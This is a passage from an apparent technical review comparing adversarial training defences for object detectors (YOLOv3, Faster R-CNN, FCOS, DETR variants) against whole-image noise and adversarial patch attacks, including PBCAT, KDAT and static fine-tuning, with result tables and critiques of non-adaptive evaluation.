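The backbone matters less for transfer between adversarially trained detectors. Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, each with ResNet-50 and with ConvNeXt-T, and tested them on attack images made for one another. The trained DN-DETR with ResNet-50 had an AP50 of 49.1 on clean images and 27.7 on attack images made for it. It scored about 34 on images made for the other two ResNet-50 detectors, and between 35.3 and 35.9 on images made for the three ConvNeXt-T detectors. One of those three was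 also a DN-DETR, so sharing a head helped the attack less than sharing a backbone did.

Li and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily between heads than between backbones. For this DN-DETR the difference is only one to two points, versus about 18 for Chen and colleagues' undefended Faster R-CNN. Adversarial training may make different backbones rely on more similar features, or the trained detector may have less accuracy that a transferred image can remove. The budgets (4 and 16) and backbones also differ, so comparing the two studies can't establish the cause.

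### Training YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on ready-made images

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned the COCO-trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on attacked versions of the PASCAL VOC 2007 training images. They made the images in advance, so this is static adversarial fine-tuning. They computed the OSFD images on the detector they were about to train and also used that detector as EBAD's victim. Whichever detector they were training, they used both detectors for CAA and YOLOv3 for Phantom Sponges.

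Each cell in the table gives the AP50 score for YOLOv3, then for Faster R-CNN. CAA has a setting of 30 and EBAD a budget of 50, in both training and testing. The OSFD test images come from the same type of detector as the one tested.

| Training images | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.8 / 79.3 | 6.0 / 3.4 | 18.1 / 24.9 | 6.6 / 3.4 |
| Clean | 75.8 / 80.4 | 17.1 / 8.0 | 28.1 / 30.2 | 8.3 / 3.6 |
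| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 / 78.1 | 35.4 / 19.5 | 36.2 / 33.9 | 27.3 / 7.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 / 76.9 | 66.3 / 70.3 | 60.6 / 59.0 | 53.0 / 38.0 |
| EBAD | 68.7 / 74.9 | 66.8 / 68.6 | 66.0 / 64.5 | 49.4 / 33.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 / 74.5 | 65.1 / 65.5 | 53.5 / 51.5 | 69.1 / 67.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 / 74.3 | 69.6 / 68.8 | 64.8 / 62.1 | 68.9 / 65.8 |

For both detectors, protection depends heavily on which attack is used in training. Training on OSFD also gives good protection against CAA and fair protection against EBAD. Training on either CAA or EBAD protects well against both CAA and EBAD but leaves the detectors very vulnerable to OSFD. Training on Phantom Sponges, which offers only one pattern to learn from, gives the least protection.

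The two detectors score within four points of each other when the test attack is the one they trained on. They differ much more when they are tested on OSFD after training on another attack. After training on CAA, YOLOv3 scores 53.0 and Faster R-CNN 38.0, and the gap is about as large after training on EBAD. Which detector loses more accuracy on clean images depends on the training attack. Training on OSFD lowers YOLOv3's clean AP50 by 2.3 points, from 75.8 to 73.5, and Faster R-CNN's by 4.8, from 79.3 to 74.5. Training on CAA lowers YOLOv3's by 3.6 points and Faster R-CNN's by 2.4, and training on EBAD lowers them by 7.1 and 4.4.

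### Does the proposal stage explain the gap?

CAA gives the fairest comparison because its images don't depend on which detector is being trained. The gap also remains when both detectors are tested on the same images. After CAA training, YOLOv3 scores 53.0 and Faster R-CNN scores 38.2 on OSFD images made using YOLOv3. On OSFD images made using Faster R-CNN, they score 61.6 and 38.0.

On the OSFD images made on YOLOv3, the CAA-trained Faster R-CNN has a much lower AP_loc than the CAA-trained YOLOv3, 45.9 to 60.0. This is most likely because Faster R-CNN makes more false detections with high confidence, which push correct ones down the ranking. Lost region proposals are a less likely explanation because the two detectors have similar CSRs, 65.8 for Faster R-CNN and 68.2 for YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN therefore finds and correctly labels almost as many of the true objects. If it had lost the proposals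 for many more objects, its CSR would be clearly lower.

This doesn't show that single-stage detectors learn to resist new attacks better. YOLOv3 trained on each attacked image two and a half times as often as Faster R-CNN, for 50 epochs rather than 20. YOLOv3 also used a DarkNet-53 backbone while Faster R-CNN used ResNet-50, and only one detector from each family was tested.

The longer schedule could also favour YOLOv3 by giving its weights more time to move away from those that the attack images were made for. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised YOLOv3's score under the mildest version of EBAD from 22.0 to 48.7, but raised Faster R-CNN's only from 28.9 to 38.0. Under OSFD, clean fine-tuning added less than two points for either detector, so this effect probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Training both detectors with ResNet-50 for the same number of epochs would be a more useful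 test.

### Which mix of attacks works best?

Training on a mix of 75% OSFD and 25% EBAD images gives both detectors their highest average score over clean images and eight attacked versions of the test set, at 70.1 for YOLOv3 and 68.5 for Faster R-CNN. Training on OSFD alone gives 67.7 and 66.4.

Training on a mix of OSFD and EBAD helps most where training on OSFD alone is weakest. Under the strongest EBAD attack, the mix scores 11.3 points higher than OSFD alone for YOLOv3 and 10.6 points higher for Faster R-CNN. On clean images, it scores at most half a point lower. The two attacks complement each other because OSFD makes small changes that mainly produce false detections, while EBAD at a budget of 50 makes large, clearly visible changes that alter labels. Adding CAA to OSFD instead of EBAD brings a smaller gain.

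Replacing some of the attacked images with clean ones is less useful. When a quarter of the training images were CAA images and the rest were clean, YOLOv3's clean score was 2 points higher than after training on CAA images alone, but its score under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. Faster R-CNN's clean score rose by 2.7 points, and its score under OSFD fell from 38.0 to 12.9. Winter and colleagues therefore recommend using attacked images only.

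### Static and adaptive tests

Ordinary adversarial training searches for a new perturbation whenever the weights change. Static fine-tuning solves an easier problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,b)}\Big[L\big(x+\delta_0(x),\,y,\,b;\,\theta\big)\Big]$$

Here δ₀ is a perturbation computed for the original weights θ₀. It stays fixed during training, so the detector can reach a low loss by learning to resist these particular perturbations. Other perturbations within the same budget may still work against it. A fair test of robustness must recompute the attack on the trained weights.

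Winter and colleagues say they tested the trained detectors against "the same set of attacks" as the undefended ones. This could mean they ran the same methods again or reused the same attacked images. The scores suggest they reused the images, because fine-tuning on clean images more than doubled YOLOv3's score under the EBAD attack. Clean fine-tuning teaches a detector nothing about attacks, so it shouldn't help that much against a freshly computed one.

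Some detectors score higher under attack than on clean images, which also suggests that the test images are old ones that weren't made against the trained detector. YOLOv3 trained on the strongest version of EBAD scores 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under the mildest version. A good adaptive attack shouldn't raise the score, because the attacker could leave the image unchanged. Old images could raise it, because the detector trained only on attacked images, and old EBAD images resemble those more than clean ones do.

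A detector can score well on adversarial images made for another detector without being robust. Winter and colleagues ran the TOG attack on one implementation of YOLOv3 and reduced its AP50 to 1.9. Another implementation of YOLOv3 scored 59.5 on the same images, compared with 75.8 on clean images. Neither detector had a defence, and the second did well mainly because the images were made for different weights.

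Adaptive tests give much lower scores. On the same PASCAL VOC test set, Li and colleagues measured an AP50 of 32.2 for their best Faster R-CNN under the classification attack at a budget of 8. Training had lowered that model's score on clean images by about 11 points. Faster R-CNN trained on OSFD scores 67.4 on OSFD images that change pixels by at most 7, and training lowered its clean score by less than 5 points. The attacks are different, but the size of the gap suggests that models with static fine-tuning would score much lower under adaptive PGD. RobustDet's high published scores had already fallen sharply under a stronger attack.

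Computing time may be one reason to reuse attacked images across detectors. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image on the GPU that Winter and colleagues used, so attacking all 4,952 test images takes about 60 hours. Attacking each of the 25 YOLOv3 versions in their results separately would take about two months on one such GPU. Twenty-step PGD needs only 20 gradient computations per image and would be a faster first check.

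The published scores are still useful in one realistic case, where a developer fine-tunes a public detector and keeps the new weights secret, and an attacker prepares images on the public version. Training YOLOv3 on OSFD images would then raise its AP50 under that attack from 6.6 to 69.1. The training would also help against images made on another kind of detector. After each detector is trained on its own OSFD images, YOLOv3 scores 69.8 on OSFD images made on Faster R-CNN, and Faster R-CNN scores 65.1 on those made on YOLOv3.

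## Do the differences hold for adversarial patches?

Some patch attacks produce much larger differences between the three kinds of detector than faint noise does. After the same training on whole-image noise, Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR scored within 2.5 points of each other under the classification attack. Under a camouflage pattern designed to hide people, detectors trained this way scored 39.6, 17.7 and 0.1, respectively. But the order changes from one patch attack to another, and findings differ between studies on which family is weakest.

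### A large change in a small area

A patch attack changes only a small part of the image, but can set the pixels there to any value. PGD at ε = 8 may change every pixel value in a 640 by 480 image, but by at most 8. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 0.8% of that image and may change values by up to 255. An attacker can print such a patch and stick it on an object, which isn't practical with noise across the whole image. Adversarial training against patches has the same goal as training against noise, except that the perturbation is confined to the patch and can be much larger.

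A network trained to resist changes of 8 has not been trained on changes of 200, so robustness to noise may not carry over to patches. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) tested ordinary adversarial training in image classifiers against patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition and stickers that disguise stop signs, and found that it gave limited protection.

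### Why the designs might respond differently

Each design offers a reason to expect a different response, but the experiments below don't isolate any of them.

In SSD, each prediction depends mostly on the features near its anchor, so a small patch might disturb only nearby predictions. However, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) points out that in YOLO 9000, pixels outside a box can influence its label because the detector predicts from a fixed grid.

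Faster R-CNN's second stage uses the features inside each proposal. A patch on a person's chest lies inside nearly every proposal for that person, while a patch on the wall behind the person lies outside most of them. Faster R-CNN might therefore resist patches beside an object better than patches on it.

In DETR, attention can spread a patch's effect across the image, but it could also help the detector by letting it rely on the uncovered parts of an object.

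### Undefended detectors show no consistent order

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 48 undefended detectors in a driving simulator. It applied existing attack patterns to simulated cars and pedestrians, with the same weather, lighting and camera positions for every pattern. The patterns weren't recomputed for each detector, so the benchmark mainly measures how well attacks transfer between detectors. The table shows AP50 for cars, including cars with ACTIVE, a camouflage that was among the strongest attacks. DDQ is a later DETR-style detector.

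| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Res2Net-101 | 87.4 | 64.0 | 49.4 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 85.0 | 51.1 | 34.9 |
| RetinaNet | EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 50.6 |
| YOLOv6 | its own | 90.7 | 82.4 | 74.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DDQ | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 55.0 | 45.7 |

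Detector family alone predicts little. DETR and DDQ belong to the same family and have the same type of backbone, but they are 41 points apart, and Faster R-CNN gains 35 points with a deeper backbone and a longer training schedule. Much of the damage also occurs without an adversarial pattern. DETR drops 52 points with a random one, so an unfamiliar paint job is enough to make it fail.

Lian and colleagues suggest that attention may explain DDQ's robustness, but DETR also relies on attention and does worst in the table. They also judge robustness mainly by recall, which makes DDQ look more robust than it does by AP50. Under ACTIVE, its recall falls only from 98.3 to 97.2, while its AP50 falls by 35 points. DDQ still puts boxes on the cars, but many of these boxes have lower confidence scores than false detections.

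Three smaller comparisons from 2026 don't settle the order:

- *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports that one attack method suppressed detections in 89.7% of cases for Faster R-CNN, 77.5% for YOLOv5 and 59.1% for the transformer-based YOLOS.
- Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, used APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. RT-DETR, a fast DETR-style detector, had a slightly higher average precision than YOLO11 (17 to 15). It also mislabelled more objects, with 29 misclassifications for every 100 robust detections, against 12 for YOLO11.
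- Thomas, Mkpong-Ruffin and colleagues (2026), in *How the Architectural Design of the Detection Model Can Enhance the Effect*, compared YOLOv8, SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR. Their abstract says that design choices contribute to both resilience and fragility, and doesn't rank the four.

Faster R-CNN is the weakest detector in the first comparison, but DETR scores lower in the simulator. On APRICOT, the ranking depends on whether missed objects or wrong labels matter more.

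### PBCAT: patches and faint noise together

PBCAT, the training method that Li, Zhu and colleagues developed, combines strong changes inside small patches with faint noise over the whole image. For Faster R-CNN, it works as follows:

1. Give each true box a 50% chance of receiving a square patch, and place the patch at a random position near the middle of the box. A fixed position would let the detector work out the box from the patch.
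2. Divide the patch into 64 small squares and keep the 32 where the loss responds most strongly to changes in the pixels.
3. Allow the pixels in those squares to change by up to 64, and add noise of up to 4 to every pixel in the image.
4. Update both perturbations through free adversarial training, using each batch eight times.

For a person whose box is 100 by 200 pixels, the patch is 63 pixels wide and covers a fifth of the box. The remaining squares cover a tenth of it.

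Earlier methods for training classifiers on patches search for the best patch position, which would require extra passes through the network for every object in the image. PBCAT needs one pass per update, regardless of the number of objects. On eight GPUs, training took 44 hours for Faster R-CNN, 38 for FCOS and 48 for DN-DETR, which is 10 to 16 hours longer than training on noise alone. Most of the extra time was spent choosing patch locations, a step that ran on the CPU and could move to the GPU.

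### PBCAT on the three kinds of detector

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested their detectors with four adaptive attacks. PGDPatch computes a separate patch for every object in COCO images, covering 1 to 5% of the object's bounding box. The other three are designed to hide people from the detector. AdvPatch is a printable patch, AdvTexture is a repeating pattern for clothes, and AdvCaT is a clothing pattern that resembles ordinary camouflage. They tested the two clothing patterns on a 3D model of a person in front of photographed backgrounds.

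All scores below are AP50. The rows for noise alone use the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu, including its adversarially pre-trained backbone.

| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Clean images | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Noise alone | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
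| FCOS | Clean images | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Noise alone | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Clean images | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Noise alone | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

Training on noise alone helps all three detectors against PGDPatch, but its effect on the attacks that hide people is inconsistent. Faster R-CNN improves under all of them. DN-DETR gains 21 points under AdvPatch but nothing under the clothing patterns. FCOS drops from 53.9 to 29.9 under AdvPatch. The noise training may have made FCOS more vulnerable to patches, or the patch optimized against the undefended version may have been weak.

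The rows for noise alone give the fairest comparison of the designs, because all three detectors followed the same recipe. Under PGDPatch, the detectors are about 5 points apart and DN-DETR leads. Under all three attacks that hide people, Faster R-CNN leads and DN-DETR comes last, by as much as 39.5 points. The small differences under whole-image noise therefore don't hold for patches in general.

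It is too early to blame DN-DETR's head for this. PGDPatch fits a new patch to each object, while each clothing attack has to find one pattern that works on many images. That search can succeed on one detector and fail on another for reasons unrelated to robustness. The PBCAT rows suggest that this happens, since FCOS does far better under AdvTexture than under AdvCaT, and DN-DETR does the reverse. Running each attack several times from different starting patterns and keeping the most harmful result for each detector would make the comparison more reliable.

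PBCAT does better than training on noise alone for every detector under every attack. But its scores can't be used to rank the three designs, because FCOS and DN-DETR were trained on weaker patches, with half the area and a limit of 32 instead of 64. This may also explain why they gained only about 1 point under PGDPatch, while Faster R-CNN gained 7.

The adversarially trained detectors resist patches made for one another fairly well. They scored between 59.9 and 83.1 against AdvPatch patterns made for another of these detectors, mostly higher than against patterns made for themselves.

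### Which part of PBCAT does the work?

Li, Zhu and colleagues tested the parts of the method on Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Whole square patches alone | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Whole square patches and noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Half the squares, chosen at random, and noise | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Half the squares, chosen by gradient, and noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

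Training on patches alone gives almost no protection, even against AdvPatch. Most of the robustness to patches comes from training on noise. Adding whole square patches to the noise improves robustness to AdvPatch but reduces it for both clothing patterns, perhaps because the detector adapts to one shape of attack. Choosing the most sensitive squares removes this drawback.

Training with larger patches doesn't prepare the detector for patterns that cover a whole outfit. With 16 squares per patch, doubling the patch's width lowered the score under AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys so much of the object that the detector has too little left to learn from.

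The backbone matters here too. Under AdvTexture, MTD scored 1.4 without an adversarially pre-trained backbone, while noise training with one scored 30.5. PBCAT only slightly lowered Faster R-CNN's score for detecting people in ordinary photographs, from 96.2 to 95.4.

### KDAT: learning from a copy of the detector

PBCAT changes the images a detector trains on. Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues (2025), in *KDAT*, changed what the detector learns from them. They copy a trained detector to get a teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and a student. The teacher processes clean images, and the student processes the same images with and without patches. The student then minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

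$$L=\alpha_1L_{\mathrm{det}}+\alpha_2L_{\mathrm{feat}}+\alpha_3L_{\mathrm{cls}}+\alpha_4L_{\mathrm{fam}}$$

The first loss is the ordinary detection loss, the only one that ordinary adversarial training uses. The second compares the student's features with the teacher's. For attacked images, the teacher receives a version with a black square in place of the patch, so that the student learns to ignore the patch rather than guess what lies behind it. The third compares the two models' class probabilities for boxes in the same area. The fourth compares their objectness scores if the detector is Faster R-CNN, or their decoder outputs if it is DETR.

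Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues fine-tuned each detector on 200 COCO images with patches made in advance, so KDAT is a form of static adversarial fine-tuning. The table shows their AP50 scores averaged over three patch attacks, only one of which was used in training.

| Detector | Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | No defence | 49.9 | 20.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary adversarial training | 34.7 | 27.1 |
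| Faster R-CNN | KDAT | 50.9 | 33.4 |
| DETR | No defence | 55.7 | 33.0 |
| DETR | Ordinary adversarial training | 55.8 | 42.8 |
| DETR | KDAT | 58.4 | 45.7 |

KDAT improves both detectors by almost the same amount under attack, 12.9 points for Faster R-CNN and 12.7 for DETR. Ordinary adversarial training, however, lowers Faster R-CNN's score on clean images by 15 points without lowering DETR's. With so few training images, Faster R-CNN may have lost some of what it had learned earlier, which the teacher's outputs in KDAT would help to prevent. DETR's higher scores don't show that it is the more robust design, because the tests for each detector used only images that had fooled its undefended version.

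The loss specific to each family contributes little. Without it, DETR scored 45.2 instead of 45.7 under attack, and 57.1 instead of 58.4 on clean images.

KDAT gives very little protection against an adaptive attack. The average number of steps needed for a successful patch rose from 325 to 351 (8%) for Faster R-CNN and from 384 to 426 (11%) for DETR. PBCAT's scores come from adaptive attacks, so they are much stronger evidence of robustness. KDAT is more useful against existing patches. On photographs of shop products with printed patches, it raised Faster R-CNN's score from 56.8 to 78.8, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 31.3. That test set contained only 30 attacked images, and DETR wasn't tested on it.

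### YOLO detectors and the limits of patch training

PBCAT did not test YOLO, but *TRACE* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on adversarial patches. Ordinary patch training lowered clean AP50 on COCO from 65.8 to 53.8 for YOLOv5 and from 68.1 to 54.0 for YOLOv8. These drops of 12 and 14 points are close to those that noise training caused for Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR on the same dataset.

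The training also covered only part of what an attacker can do. The detectors were trained on patches rotated by up to 30 degrees, and in several example images their confidence dropped at larger rotations. TRACE is meant to avoid this by modelling how patches change the backbone's features and training on those changes instead of on particular patches. It kept more clean accuracy than ordinary patch training on YOLOv8 (58.0), but not on YOLOv5 (53.8).

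Repeating the training doesn't fully protect detectors from patches either. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) alternated between making new patches for YOLOv10 and training the detector on them. Detectors from later rounds were more robust, but patches made against them still reduced their accuracy well below its clean level.

Patch training can also teach a detector that the adversarial pattern itself means "person" if the pattern appears only on people. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Detectors Learn the Wrong Thing*, measured this by showing detectors the pattern with nobody wearing it. One form of adversarial training produced false detections in 46.9% of these tests. Their method, which trains the detector to tell a person in patterned clothes from the pattern alone, reduced the rate to 7.3% and improved robustness in all three detector families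 they tried.

PBCAT places its patches only inside ground-truth boxes, so it could create the same shortcut, with the detector treating the pattern itself as a person. Its tests of whether a pattern hides people wouldn't reveal this, because a detector that had learned the shortcut would score well on them. Testing the trained Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on patterned clothes hanging on a rack would show whether any of them is more prone to the shortcut.
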